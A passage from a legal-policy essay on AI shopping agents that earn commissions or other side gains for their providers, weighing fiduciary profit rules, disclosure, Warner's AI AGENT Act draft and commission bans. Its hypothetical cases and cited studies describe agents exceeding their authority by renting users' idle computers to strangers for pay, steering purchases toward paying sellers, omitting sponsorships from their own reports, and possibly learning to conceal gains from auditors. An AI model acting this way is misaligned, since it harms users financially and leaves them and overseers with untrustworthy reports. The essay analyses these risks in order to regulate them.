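An auditor with access to the provider's logs and payment records could detect the gain much more easily. In case 1, the system prompt would contain the instruction to favour the paying seller, the log might show that the agent had seen the cheaper offer, and the accounts would show the $40. In case 3, there would be no instruction, but the pattern of purchases and payments might still reveal the preference. If developers audit agents during training, penalising only the side gains they detect could teach an agent to conceal them.

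Records outside the company are less helpful. Agents use their customers' credentials, so courts and regulators lack a record tying an agent's actions to the company responsible, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. They want agents to carry credentials that identify the user, the company in control and the limits of the agent's authority.

A regulator can investigate without waiting for someone to sue over $40, and can consider all the small gains together. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits alone would not be enough, because users can't see the steering and each loses little. They would require companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission if an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or departs from its instructions in a major and harmful way. Case 4 would probably have to be reported if the provider noticed it. Case 2 would not, because the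 agent did what the user asked and cost them nothing.

Discovering a breach doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held liable for it. Kelly describes the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii with billions of dollars and a great deal of land. A newspaper exposé, an investigation by the state's attorney general and a federal tax audit uncovered widespread abuse, including alleged kickbacks to two trustees from a property deal. The trustees lost their positions, but Kelly says they largely escaped liability.

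### Following the money

A strict duty makes a commission much easier to recover once the user discovers it, because the user doesn't have to explain the agent's choice. In the headphone example, a payment from the sponsor would appear in the provider's accounts even though the recommendation looked sound. The duty doesn't, however, help users discover such payments.

Hill Dickinson's *Secret commissions* (2026) draws a similar lesson from *Expert Tooling*. Claimants no longer have to prove that a broker was dishonest, because recovery depends on whether the broker disclosed the commission. The payer and the recipient also both have records of the payment, so evidence can survive if one of them goes out of business, as Utilitywise did.

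Kelly cites a similar observation by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who think courts can detect self-dealing more easily than carelessness. If so, courts have less need for a multiplier with hidden commissions than with bad work, at least once a case reaches court.

Providers may switch to benefits that leave no payment record, such as cheap advertising from a seller or the use of customers' purchase data. A strict duty could cover these benefits too, but somebody would have to notice them first.

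A provider can profit by switching to a benefit that is harder to detect, even if that benefit is worth less. Suppose that good payment records give the provider a 50% chance of losing a $40 commission, so it keeps $20 on average. If it instead takes data worth $30, with a 5% chance of having to hand over that value, it keeps $28.50 on average.

On balance, the strict duty still makes proof easier. A commission rewards the provider for each sale, whereas general favours and data are harder to tie to a particular purchase and so give the provider less reason to influence it. The duty is least effective against a company that sells its own goods, as Amazon does, because it can profit from steering users to those goods without receiving a commission.

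## What should be handed over when the user lost nothing?

Once a user has shown that a provider took a side gain, a court must then decide how much the provider should pay. In cases 2 (harmless commission) and 4 (idle computers), the user receives money only if the court measures the provider's gain rather than the user's loss. The last two columns of the table show what the item costs the user after each kind of payment.

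| Case | Compensation | Account of profits | Final cost after compensation | Final cost after an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid steering | $25 | $40 | $425 | $410 |
| 2. Harmless commission | $0 | $15 | $425 | $410 |
| 3. Untaught steering | $25 | $40 | $425 | $410 |
| 4. Idle computers | $0 | $30 | No purchase | No purchase |

Compensation leaves the user paying $425, the lowest price on offer. In all three purchases, an account of profits leaves them paying $410, which is what the seller kept after paying the commission. In effect, the user receives the discount the seller gave the provider.

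### Choosing between the two

A user in case 1 can't collect both the $25 and the $40. Lord Leggatt's account of the old Court of Chancery, in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze* judgment, helps to explain why. If a trustee had spent trust money without authority, the beneficiary could either reject the payment and have the trustee replace the money, or adopt the transaction and take any profit from it. The beneficiary couldn't do both, because that would have meant treating the same transaction as cancelled and as valid.

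A user who claims $25 in case 1 is arguing that the agent should never have made the $450 purchase. A user who claims $40 accepts the purchase at that price and claims the commission as money the provider collected for the user. A user who received both sums would have paid only $385 for the item, which is less than either seller asked and less than the favoured seller kept.

According to Lord Burrows, a claimant in English law can wait to choose until judgment, after an inquiry into the profits, and can change that choice if the defendant doesn't pay. This helps the user of an AI agent, who will rarely know at the start how much the seller paid.

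### Does the user get a windfall?

A shopper who bought the item in case 2 without an agent would pay $425. The agent's user gets the same item without having to shop for it, and then receives $15 as well. It seems strange that the user should end up better off than if the provider had never taken a commission.

Lord Briggs accepted that principals often receive money that the fiduciary could not have obtained for them, as in *Keech*, *Regal* and *Boardman*. He called this "the necessary price to pay" for enforcing the profit rule strictly. That answer gives no reason to want a strict rule, so it will satisfy only people who already think one is worth having.

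The US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) gives a better answer. If someone makes a wrongful profit without costing the victim anything, a court can't return both of them to where they started. It can give the profit to the victim, who is then better off than before, or leave it with the wrongdoer. In case 2, either the user or the provider will end up with $15 they shouldn't have, and courts of equity have traditionally preferred to take it from the wrongdoer. This is a good reason not to let the provider keep the money but, like deterrence, it doesn't show that the user should have it.

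The windfall may also be smaller than it looks, because a commission can affect the price. In the UK Supreme Court's *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014), a group of investors had paid €211.5 million for the company that held a long lease of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Their agent, Cedar, had negotiated the purchase and, without their informed consent, had agreed to take a €10 million fee from the seller if the sale went through. The trial judge would not assume without evidence that the investors had overpaid. But the Supreme Court thought it common sense that a seller willing to pay Cedar €10 million might well have accepted a lower price, possibly €201.5 million.

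The seller in case 2 charges everyone $425, so the user could not have bought the item for $410. But if most sellers paid commissions, they would probably recover some of the cost by charging everyone a little more, and no individual buyer could prove how much of their $425 was due to commissions.

Lord Leggatt's further objection to taking more than the principal lost was based on the facts of *Murad*. The hotel manager and the two sisters were dividing a single sum, the profit on resale. Any increase in his share reduced theirs by the same amount, so his gain from the deception had to equal their loss, and Lord Leggatt thought it incoherent to take more than that. The same reasoning applies to an agent that buys widgets for $9,000 and bills the principal for $10,000. It doesn't apply to case 2, where the $15 came from the seller.

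### Liu, Sripetch and victims who lost no money

The question of whether a victim must have lost money has recently come up in American securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had for decades asked courts to take the profits of people who broke its rules. The sums taken often exceeded those profits, and the SEC often sent the money to the Treasury.

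In *Liu v SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court let the SEC keep seeking disgorgement but set limits. The SEC could take only net profits, and the award had to be for victims, which ruled out its practice of paying the money into the Treasury. Defendants could now argue that if nobody had lost money, there were no victims.

Ongkaruck Sripetch made that argument. He had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of them, he and his associates acquired shares, promoted the company and sold when the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, and Sripetch replied that it had no evidence his schemes had caused investors any financial loss. Two federal appeals courts had held that the SEC didn't need such evidence, and a third that it did.

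On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the SEC. It held that a victim must have suffered an interference with a legally protected interest but need not have lost any money. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on old property cases. In one, a company used someone else's egg-washing machine without permission. The owner had no use for the machine at the time, but the company still had to hand over its profits from using it.

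The egg-washing case closely resembles case 4 and didn't depend on a duty of loyalty. An American user might therefore be able to claim the $30 from whoever received it, even if the provider was not a fiduciary, because the agent used the user's machines without permission.

*Sripetch* is less helpful in case 2. Sripetch didn't dispute that he had violated his victims' legal rights, so the court didn't have to say what those rights were. A user claiming the $15 would have to identify a right that the commission violated, most obviously the right to a loyal agent. Without a fiduciary duty, a user who lost no money has no violated right to rely on either.

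Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, stress that the Supreme Court left much undecided. Soon after *Liu*, Congress passed a provision that expressly allows disgorgement. The SEC argues that this provision once again lets it keep the money, but the Court didn't rule on that argument. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, would give defendants a right to a jury when the SEC seeks disgorgement under the new provision.

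### When the user is happy with the choice

A loss is harder to define when the items on offer differ. Suppose an agent helps a user choose between two $900 sofas. The maker of one pays the provider $60, and the agent recommends that sofa. The user buys it and likes it, although the other would have suited them slightly better.

It isn't clear what this user has lost. If the sofa is worth $900, they have lost nothing in market value. A court could try to work out which sofa the user would have chosen with impartial advice, and how much more they would have enjoyed it. But the user's idea of a good sofa may have come partly from the agent.

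A court could also ask whether the user regrets the purchase, but few users would recover much. In the book experiment, people whom a chatbot had steered valued their books about as much as other participants did. Salvi and colleagues also found in a pilot that people almost always gave up their book for $2, so any sums would be small. Satisfaction isn't good evidence that the advice was sound, either. Participants who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used a search page, but they were no more confident that they had picked the right book.

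If the provider is a fiduciary, an account of profits avoids these difficulties. The user can claim the $60 without regretting the purchase or showing that the other sofa was better. Liking the sofa is different from agreeing that the provider may keep the $60, especially if the user has never heard of the payment. A happy user who learns the facts can still let the provider keep the money, just as Regal's shareholders could have approved the directors' profits afterwards.

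### Counting the profit

To take an account, a court starts with everything the fiduciary received, deducts the reasonable expenses of obtaining it, and may then let the fiduciary keep an equitable allowance. In *Rukhadze*, $179 million remained after expenses, and the 25% allowance was worth about $45 million. The trial judge granted it for the men's "exceptional deployment of time, effort and skill" and for the risks they had taken. She didn't derive the 25% from any calculation. The Court of Appeal could not say it was outside the range open to her, and Lord Leggatt didn't criticise such a broad estimate.

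If a court gave the provider in case 2 the same allowance, the provider would keep $3.75 and pay the user $11.25. In case 1, the user would receive $30, which is still more than the $25 loss. But with an allowance of more than 37.5%, the account would be worth less than $25, and the user should choose compensation instead.

A fiduciary can deduct only the expenses of obtaining the profit in question, and a provider would presumably have trained its AI model with or without this commission. The high cost of training is therefore a weak reason to let the provider keep more than 25%, even though it could argue that without the model the agent would have bought nothing and the seller would have paid nothing. If the cost of training were spread across commissions, a provider that was losing money overall could also claim to have made no profit on any of them, and keep them all.

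The provider has a better claim to deduct the cost of the computing used for the purchase. If the user pays a subscription, they have already covered that cost, and deducting it would charge them twice. If the service is free, the commission may be the provider's only payment. If the computing cost $2, the profit in case 2 would be $13, and the user would receive $9.75 after a 25% allowance.

A larger allowance is harder to justify. The three men in *Rukhadze* spent years recovering the family's assets, and that work earned the fees. The provider in case 2 was already shopping for the user, and collecting $15 from the seller took no extra skill or risk. The provider could also have charged the user a fee or asked to keep the commission. An order to pay $11.25 would therefore be generous to the provider, and a court could reasonably allow it nothing beyond its computing costs.

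Sometimes the principal's property produces only part of a profit. *Sripetch* mentions a Kentucky man who opened a cave to tourists, though about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not enter the cave from his own land, but the court gave him a third of the profits. Similarly, if the agent in case 4 had earned $90 by running strangers' jobs on one machine rented by the user and two equally powerful machines belonging to the provider, the user's share would be $30.

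Courts can also order someone to hand over only the profits from a set period. In *Warman International v Dwyer* (1995), a senior employee diverted his employer's right to distribute Italian gearboxes in Australia to his own business. The employer would probably have kept that right for only one more year. The High Court of Australia made him hand over the profits from two years, adding the second to cover what he had gained from hiring the employer's staff and using their contacts.

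A fiduciary can't count on such a division, though. Boardman and Tom Phipps bought their shares with their own money, but the court treated the whole profit as the trust's and rewarded them only through the allowance. A provider that combined its own resources with a user's might be treated the same way.

### Gains that no single user produced

Some side gains depend on the combined purchases of thousands of users. Suppose a seller promises a provider $50,000 at the end of the year if the provider's agent buys at least 10,000 items for its users. The agent buys 10,400, so the provider gets the money. If the agent had skipped any one purchase, the provider would still have received the full $50,000. A court that applied a but-for test to each purchase separately would therefore conclude that the provider owed nothing to any user.

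It is sensible to consider the purchases together. The provider received the rebate because it was buying for all these people, and it would have received nothing if it had refused payments from sellers. Dividing the rebate equally would give $4.81 for each purchase, although a court might prefer to divide it according to how much each user spent. *FHR* cites a 1927 decision that applied the same principle to a trustee who recommended a firm of stockbrokers to his fellow trustees and received a commission from the firm. He held the commission for the trust. The main difference here is that the rebate belongs to thousands of people.

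It is harder to decide what should be handed over when the gain comes from pooled data. Suppose a provider studies the records of a million tasks and uses them to improve its agent. Nobody pays it for doing this, so at first there is no money to hand over. The better agent may later bring in an extra $10 million, but the provider's engineers and computers will have contributed to that too. *Warman* shows that a court can roughly estimate what each contributed, though the court in that case had a definite business and its yearly profits to work from.

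Another approach is to charge the provider for using the data. In a 1946 Virginia case cited in *Sripetch*, a coal company had permission to carry coal from one tract across the claimant's property by rail, but it also carried coal from other tracts without permission. The claimant admitted that this did him almost no damage, but he kept an award of $500 as a fair value for the benefit to the company. A fair value for the task records might be what the provider would have paid for similar data elsewhere. If that was $2 million, each task would be worth $2.

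Users would still have to connect the gain to their own information. A single user's records among a million make no noticeable difference, just as the estate's few votes made none in the Singapore case about the three brothers. As with the rebate, the users have a much better argument if a court considers them as a group.

Even as a group, users might not have the right to profit from this information. A provider could argue, as in *Aas v Benham*, that the information was of no use to its users, since someone buying a sofa doesn't need statistics about a million shoppers. The argument would be weaker if the records were confidential. Lord Leggatt pointed out that courts can take away the profits made by misusing confidential information, and thought this justified even if the person entitled to the information would never have used it.

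A court that could not estimate the gain should not invent a figure. Lord Toulson wrote in a 2014 case that an award reflecting neither the claimant's loss nor the wrongdoer's profit would be a penalty. If the estimate came to $2 a task, paying a million people might cost more than it was worth. *Liu* left open whether the SEC may collect profits that it can't feasibly return to investors, and *Sripetch* didn't settle the point. An account of profits therefore suits the rebate much better than the data. For the data, it would be easier to agree on a price beforehand.

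### If the provider is bankrupt

By the time *FHR* reached the UK Supreme Court, Cedar no longer disputed that it had to pay the investors €10 million. The court had to decide whether the investors owned that money or were merely owed it, a question judges had answered inconsistently for 200 years. It held that an agent who accepts a bribe or secret commission holds it on constructive trust, so the money belonged to the investors.

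The difference between owning the money and being owed it matters most when the provider can't pay everyone. If a failed provider has $10 million left and owes $100 million, a user with an ordinary claim for $40 would receive about $4. A user who owns the $40, and can show that it is still among the provider's assets, gets all of it before other creditors get anything.

An owner can also claim whatever the fiduciary bought with the money. In *Attorney General for Hong Kong v Reid* (1993), a corrupt official used bribes to buy property in New Zealand, and the court treated the property as belonging to his principal. A user could claim much less this way from a provider that had spent its commissions on electricity and wages.

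The usual objection is that this is unfair to the agent's other creditors, such as suppliers and staff, who have done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court replied that the commission should never have been among the agent's assets. It admitted that the same is true of other money an insolvent person has because they broke their obligations. It added that a commission has often made the deal worse for the principal, who can then fairly claim it.

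That second reply doesn't work in case 2, where the commission cost the user nothing. If the provider went bankrupt, the user could recover $15 they had never lost while an unpaid supplier recovered only a fraction of what it was owed. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of result partly because it wanted a simple rule. It also thought it would be odd to give someone whose agent took a bribe weaker rights than the trust had against Boardman, who was honest.

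Ownership could also help the user in case 4, if the agent's account belongs to a provider that owes fiduciary duties. Suppose the agent used the $30 to buy cryptocurrency that is now worth $90. Lord Leggatt explained that one purpose of a constructive trust is to give the principal any increase in value, so the user could claim the cryptocurrency instead of $30. If the agent opened the account under an invented name, the user would have a better chance once someone withdrew the money knowing where it came from, because a court could then order that person to return it.

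## How does a strict duty compare with disclosure, fault-based and loss-based rules?

Lawmakers could treat side gains less strictly than the profit rule does. They could require providers to tell users about payments from sellers, make providers pay only for losses, or make them pay only for losses they caused by carelessness. Lawmakers could also go further than the profit rule and ban commissions.

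A rule against carelessness would be the least strict. As under any loss-based rule, the user would recover at most $25 in case 1 (paid steering) and case 3 (untaught steering), and nothing in case 2 (harmless commission) or case 4 (idle computers). In case 3, the user would also have to show that the provider should have tested its agent better.

English consumer credit law lets a court ask whether the whole relationship was unfair. According to *The Motor Finance Litigation* (Whayman, 2026), courts now use this law to deal with car dealers' secret commissions. But the results of a fairness test are hard to predict. Johnson won in *Hopcraft*, where his dealer's commission was 25% of the loan. The payments in cases 1 and 2 are about 9% and 3.5% of the price, and a judge applying a similar test to shopping might think them too small to matter.

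### Telling the user about a commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its Endorsement Guides how it applies the law on deceptive advertising to endorsements, including payments that might affect an endorsement's credibility. The FTC doesn't expect an endorser to disclose every detail, as long as consumers learn enough to judge how much the endorser's connection to the seller matters. A shopping agent could probably comply by stating next to its recommendation that the seller pays the agent's provider a commission, and it might not have to give the amount.

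A notice like this costs the provider almost nothing, and in case 2 it may be all that most users want. In case 1 it would help only a user who responded by checking other sellers. A user who read it and bought the item anyway would still pay $25 too much, and the provider would keep the $40.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough. A consumer needs time, attention and skill to use it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Someone who delegates a purchase to an agent may never see the options it rejected. The book experiment supports their doubts, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change how many people chose sponsored books.

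Disclosure also depends on what the provider knows. In case 3 the provider could reveal the payment but not the preference its agent picked up in training. In case 4 it can't reveal the $30 because it doesn't know about it.

### When has the user really agreed?

Under the profit rule, a fiduciary can keep a gain only with the principal's informed consent, and getting that consent is much harder than publishing a notice. The leading English case on partly disclosed commissions is *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), in which a couple short of money used a broker to find a loan. The broker received a £1,000 fee from the borrowers and another £240 from the lender (Tettenborn, 2007, *Not-so-secret commissions*).

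The borrowers knew that the lender might pay the broker, but not how much. Pinsent Masons' *Wilson & Another v Hurstanger Ltd* explains that the Court of Appeal thought they needed to know the amount to understand the broker's conflict of interest, because borrowers in that market were likely to be vulnerable and unsophisticated. The broker had therefore breached his duty, and the borrowers could claim compensation directly from the lender, which knew he was acting for them.

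The broker had to prove that he had made full disclosure. According to New Law Journal's *Hurstanger Ltd v Wilson* (2007), an agent can't meet this burden by saying just enough to make the principal suspicious, or by showing that the principal would have agreed if asked. The agent also has to disclose more than the facts that would have changed the principal's mind. Maitland Chambers' *FHR European Ventures LLP v Ramsey Neil Mankarious, Cedar Capital Partners* (2011) records that the trial judge in the *FHR* hotel case asked only whether a fact might have affected the principal's decision.

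The court in *Hurstanger* treated the £240 as "half-secret", and so less serious than a bribe. In *Hopcraft* the UK Supreme Court abolished this middle category, so a fiduciary's commission is now either properly authorised or not (Gough Square Chambers, 2026). Wilberforce Chambers consider that *Hurstanger* now matters only as a guide to how much a fiduciary must disclose. EM Law (2025) report that the Court of Appeal in *Expert Tooling* required disclosure of all the material details, including the amount of the commission, how the broker calculated it and its effect on the price of electricity.

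These cases leave little room for consent through terms of service. If a provider's terms say that it "may receive compensation from merchants", most users won't read the sentence, and those who do won't learn who pays, how much, or whether the payment affects what the agent buys. Mondaq's *Supreme Court ruling in Hopcraft v Wrench and Johnson v FirstRand Bank* reads the Supreme Court as rejecting vague small print of this kind. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a user may also let an AI agent accept a website's terms without asking first. If the agent accepts the terms that disclose its own provider's commission, the user has not consented to that commission.

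Proper consent can be simple. The screen on which a user approves a purchase in OpenAI's wallet could also show the commission. In case 2, it might say that the seller will pay the provider $15, that no other seller offers a better price, and that the user can have the $15 instead. Some users would let the provider keep it in return for a free service. In case 1, the screen would also have to say that another seller offers an equal item for $25 less, and hardly anyone would agree to that. Requiring consent would therefore separate the harmless commission from the harmful one without a court having to calculate anyone's loss.

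It works less well in case 3, because the provider may ask for consent in good faith without knowing that its agent passed over a cheaper offer. The Restatement requires an agent to disclose material facts that it knows or should know. If the agent's log recorded the $425 offer, a court could easily decide that the provider should have known about it. If the agent never looked at the cheaper seller, the provider would have a better case for keeping the $40.

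Asking about every purchase would also annoy people. A provider might instead ask once for permission to keep up to 4% of every sale. If courts treated a quick tap on that request as sufficient consent, the strict duty would be little more than a disclosure rule. The duty's strictness in practice therefore depends largely on what courts accept as consent.

### A duty of loyalty from Congress

The most developed proposal in the United States is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is pending, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

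The bill is partly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use an agent of their choice to shop or manage their accounts. In return, the agent would owe its user duties that Warner's office calls "fiduciary-like" in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026).

Warner's U.S. Senate discussion draft, published on 29 June, forbids an agent to act in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". A "custodial user agent" is the software, and the draft has a separate term for the company that provides it. Read literally, the ban would never apply to a commission, because software doesn't receive the money. A court would probably read it less literally, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the provider in the ban.

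The detriment requirement is a deliberate limit. The user suffered a detriment in case 1 by paying $25 too much. In case 2 the user lost nothing, so the provider could keep the $15. The four directors in *Regal* would also have won under a detriment test, because nobody proved that the company had lost money.

The draft also forbids agents from causing reasonably foreseeable harm or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. A user in case 2 could argue that they expected the agent not to take a commission. But *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, suggests that agents might earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as they don't put their own interests above the consumer's.

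The draft is much stricter about data. An agent may not use a user's data for advertising, profiling, sale "or any other secondary commercial purpose", and no proof is needed that the user was worse off. So a provider could keep a $15 commission from a seller if it didn't harm the user, but couldn't sell a record of the same purchase for $2, even if the sale was just as harmless. The difference may reflect how hard it is to trace harm from data, but harm from a commission can be just as hard to trace.

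The draft also treats consent differently, since no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive the agent's duties. It is therefore stricter than the profit rule on harmful side gains.

Four other provisions would help to enforce these duties:

- **Registration.** Providers must register with the FTC before their agents can use the platforms' new interfaces. The FTC may accept a provider's own statement that it complies, but it or an independent certifier must evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC can later remove a provider that breaks the rules.
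- **Records.** An agent must keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request.
- **Responsibility.** Providers must take reasonable measures to make their agents comply. They answer for "a pattern or practice" of violations by an agent.
- **Penalties.** The FTC must count every affected user as a separate violation.

The records would help in cases 1 and 3 if they showed that the agent had seen the $425 offer. They might not show the $40, because a payment to the provider isn't an action by the agent. Adding payments to the list would be a small but very useful change to the bill.

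Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that records can yet show why an agent acted as it did. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) adds that an agent's plausible mistake about what a user wants may be hard to tell from favouritism towards its provider. For example, an agent that recommends the sponsored sofa may have honestly guessed that the user cares most about comfort. The $60 from the sofa's maker is enough to trigger the profit rule, without anyone having to decide whether the other sofa was better, as a detriment test would require.

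The rule on patterns suits case 3, where an untaught preference would show up over many purchases and the provider couldn't defend itself by saying it had intended nothing. It suits case 4 less well, because a single night of paid jobs isn't a pattern. The rented computers may also fall outside the bill unless they belong to one of the large platforms.

Counting each user separately could make penalties very large. Existing law allows more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of an FTC rule. If a provider knowingly took $40 from each of 1,000 users, it would gain $40,000 and risk a penalty of more than $50 million. This would deter providers as a multiplied award would, without giving one user money from other people's purchases. But the draft gives users no right to sue, so they would depend on the FTC. Goodman warns that the FTC has become more political since the US Supreme Court confirmed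 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President can dismiss its commissioners. The draft overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with it, so users might still be able to sue under ordinary agency law.

### Four obligations for providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers. Their August 2026 brief proposes that these companies:

1. disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions;
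2. make sure that the agent doesn't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
3. use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
4. get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

The second obligation covers cases 1 and 3, if a $25 overpayment counts as material. Only the first applies in case 2, so the provider could keep the $15 if it disclosed the commission. Like Warner's draft, the brief is stricter about data than about money, since the third obligation applies even if no user is harmed.

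The profit rule may not cover an airline's payment to the company that trained the model behind an AI travel agent. The Stanford proposal would place a duty to disclose on developers as well as deployers, so that company would itself have to disclose the payment.

The proposed duty would also apply only when an agent acts within the authority its user has delegated. This follows the American pensions statute of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Congress would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties, so the duty might not cover shopping agents at first.

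Limiting the duty to delegated tasks causes a problem in case 4. The user asked for help with a software project and never authorised the agent to run jobs for strangers, so the provider could argue that this work fell outside the delegation. An agent would then escape the duty by exceeding its authority. The profit rule avoids this problem, since the shipmaster in *Shallcross v Oldham* had to pay because he had no right to use the ship for himself.

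The brief's doubts about private lawsuits are a good reason for audits, but not for stopping users from claiming the money once an audit has found it. The brief doesn't say who should end up with the $40.

### Banning commissions

Britain banned commissions for human financial advisers on retail investment advice at the end of 2012. The Netherlands introduced a ban on 1 January 2013 that also covered mortgages and life insurance.

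In Britain, a 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that advisers were recommending fewer of the products that used to pay high commissions. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, but clients now paid for advice directly, and some paid more for it than before. The review found little evidence that people who wanted advice couldn't get it. But a 2016 review by the Treasury and the regulator concluded that many people with small sums to invest couldn't afford advice. The Dutch government's 2018 evaluation was broadly favourable, though some customers were reluctant to pay a separate fee.

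Britain raised the qualifications that advisers needed at the same time as it introduced the ban, so the ban may not explain all of the changes. The change in what advisers recommended is the most persuasive evidence that the ban had an effect, because higher qualifications wouldn't obviously turn advisers away from the products that had paid them most.

The problem of access may be smaller for AI agents. A human adviser has to spend hours on a client with £5,000 to invest, and the fee can use up much of the benefit. An agent's computing costs for a purchase may be a dollar or two, so a low fee could cover them. But many people now use AI for free, and even a low fee would put some of them off.

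A ban is simple to apply because an inspector only has to find a payment, whether or not the user lost money, agreed or was happy with the purchase. This is a weakness in case 2, where the ban would stop a user from accepting a free service in return for a $15 commission that did them no harm. The profit rule lets the user make that choice. In case 4 a ban on commissions would do nothing, because the $30 was a payment for work.

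### Crediting the user by default

A provider could also build strict accounting into its product. Whenever a seller paid the provider because of a user's purchase, the provider's payment system would match the money to that purchase, show it on the receipt and credit it to the user. The provider could keep the money only if the user had agreed. It could promise this in its contract, as Greenwood suggests for other kinds of loyalty, so that users wouldn't have to prove that the provider was a fiduciary.

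In case 1, if the $40 goes to the user, the $450 item costs them $410, which is less than the $425 item. A loyal agent should then choose the seller that pays the commission. The commission becomes a discount for the buyer, and the provider has no reason to instruct its agent to seek it. Sellers might as well cut their prices instead. Cashback websites already work partly like this, since they collect commissions from shops and pass on a share to shoppers.

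The agent's own account of its gains is a poor source, because models in the flight experiment often left out the sponsorship. The provider's bank and payment records are better. For case 4, the provider could stop its agents from opening accounts and allow them to receive money only into an account in the user's name. If an agent earned $30 overnight, the user would have it by morning, and no court would have to identify the owner of an invented account.

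The system would handle a year-end rebate less well, because the provider wouldn't know each user's share until the seller paid. It couldn't credit the value of pooled data without first setting a price. A dishonest provider could also have sellers pay a sister company, so an outsider would still need to check the books. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make FTC registration conditional on meeting technical standards for verifying agents. A complete record of payments could be another condition.

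### The rules side by side

The table assumes that the provider in each case is subject to the rule, and that the user hasn't agreed to let anyone else keep the gain. Where the result depends on disclosure, it also assumes that the provider has disclosed what it knows.

| Rule | Case 1: paid steering | Case 2: harmless commission | Case 3: untaught steering | Case 4: idle computers | Ease of proof | Cost to honest providers |
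|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for careless or deliberate loss | User gets $25 | Provider keeps $15 | User gets $25 if the provider was careless | User gets nothing | Hard: loss, and often fault | Low: testing |
| Disclosure alone | Provider keeps $40 | Provider keeps $15 | Provider keeps $40 | No effect | Easy once someone finds the payment | Very low |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Forbidden; possible penalty | Provider keeps $15 | Forbidden; provider answers for a pattern | Uncertain | Moderate: detriment, with help from records | Moderate: registration, records, limits on data |
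| Stanford proposal | Forbidden | Provider keeps $15 | Forbidden | Uncertain | Moderate: harm to the user's interests | Moderate: disclosure, testing, limits on data |
| Ban on commissions | No payment allowed | No payment allowed | No payment allowed | No effect | Easy once someone finds the payment | High: no commission even with consent |
| Strict duty to account | User gets $40 | User gets $15 | User gets $40 | User gets $30 if the provider holds it | Easy once someone finds the payment | Moderate to high: consent or lost commissions |
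| Credit by default | User gets $40 | User gets $15 | User gets $40 | User gets $30 if it reaches the user's account | Usually no claim needed | Moderate to high: new systems and lost commissions |

Langbein's best-interest defence would fall between compensation and the strict duty, since the provider would have to justify the purchase instead of the user having to challenge it.

Under three of the rules, a provider that gives its user only a general notice cannot keep the $15 in case 2. All three are expensive for providers, so the choice between them and the milder rules depends partly on how much those costs would hurt users.

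### What would strictness cost?

Commissions pay for services that users would otherwise have to pay for themselves. Suppose an agent costs its provider $3 a month per user, and sellers pay 4% of each sale, the rate that ChatGPT's first checkout service charged Shopify merchants. A user who spends $100 a month brings in $4, which covers the cost. If the provider had to credit commissions to users, it would have to charge each of them about $3 a month. The user who spends $100 would then be about $1 better off, and one who spends $500 would get a $20 credit and be about $17 better off. But one who spends only $20 would get 80 cents and be about $2.20 worse off. Commissions let heavy shoppers subsidize light ones, who may well be poorer.

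Davis Wright Tremaine think the limits on using data for advertising in Warner's bill could push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. A strict rule on commissions would push them in the same direction. Some users would pay, and others would go back to a shop's own assistant, which owes them no loyalty. Consent reduces this problem, because a provider could offer a paid version that credits every commission to the user and a free version that keeps the commissions, and explain the difference.

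The effect on prices is harder to predict. In Britain, charges on investment products fell when commissions ended, and sellers of ordinary goods might also cut prices if they no longer had to pay agents. But they might spend the money on advertising instead, and buyers would then pay the provider's fee on top of the same prices.

A strict duty also gives providers a reason not to promise loyalty, since a provider that wants to keep its commissions can present itself as a shop. Users might end up with fewer loyal agents, each under a stricter duty. Warner's bill is better in this respect because its duties would apply to every agent that uses the platforms' new interfaces, and providers couldn't remove them in their terms of service.

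Finally, a strict duty could make agents less enterprising. An agent might find that its user's machines were idle and that it could rent them out safely and legally. But the provider would probably switch this feature off if it had to hand over all the earnings while paying for the agent's work and answering for any mistakes. Many users would prefer to have it off because they wouldn't want strangers' jobs running on their computers. Others would like the income, and the provider could ask them beforehand to agree to an equal split. The user and the provider would then each make $15 a night on the figures in case 4.
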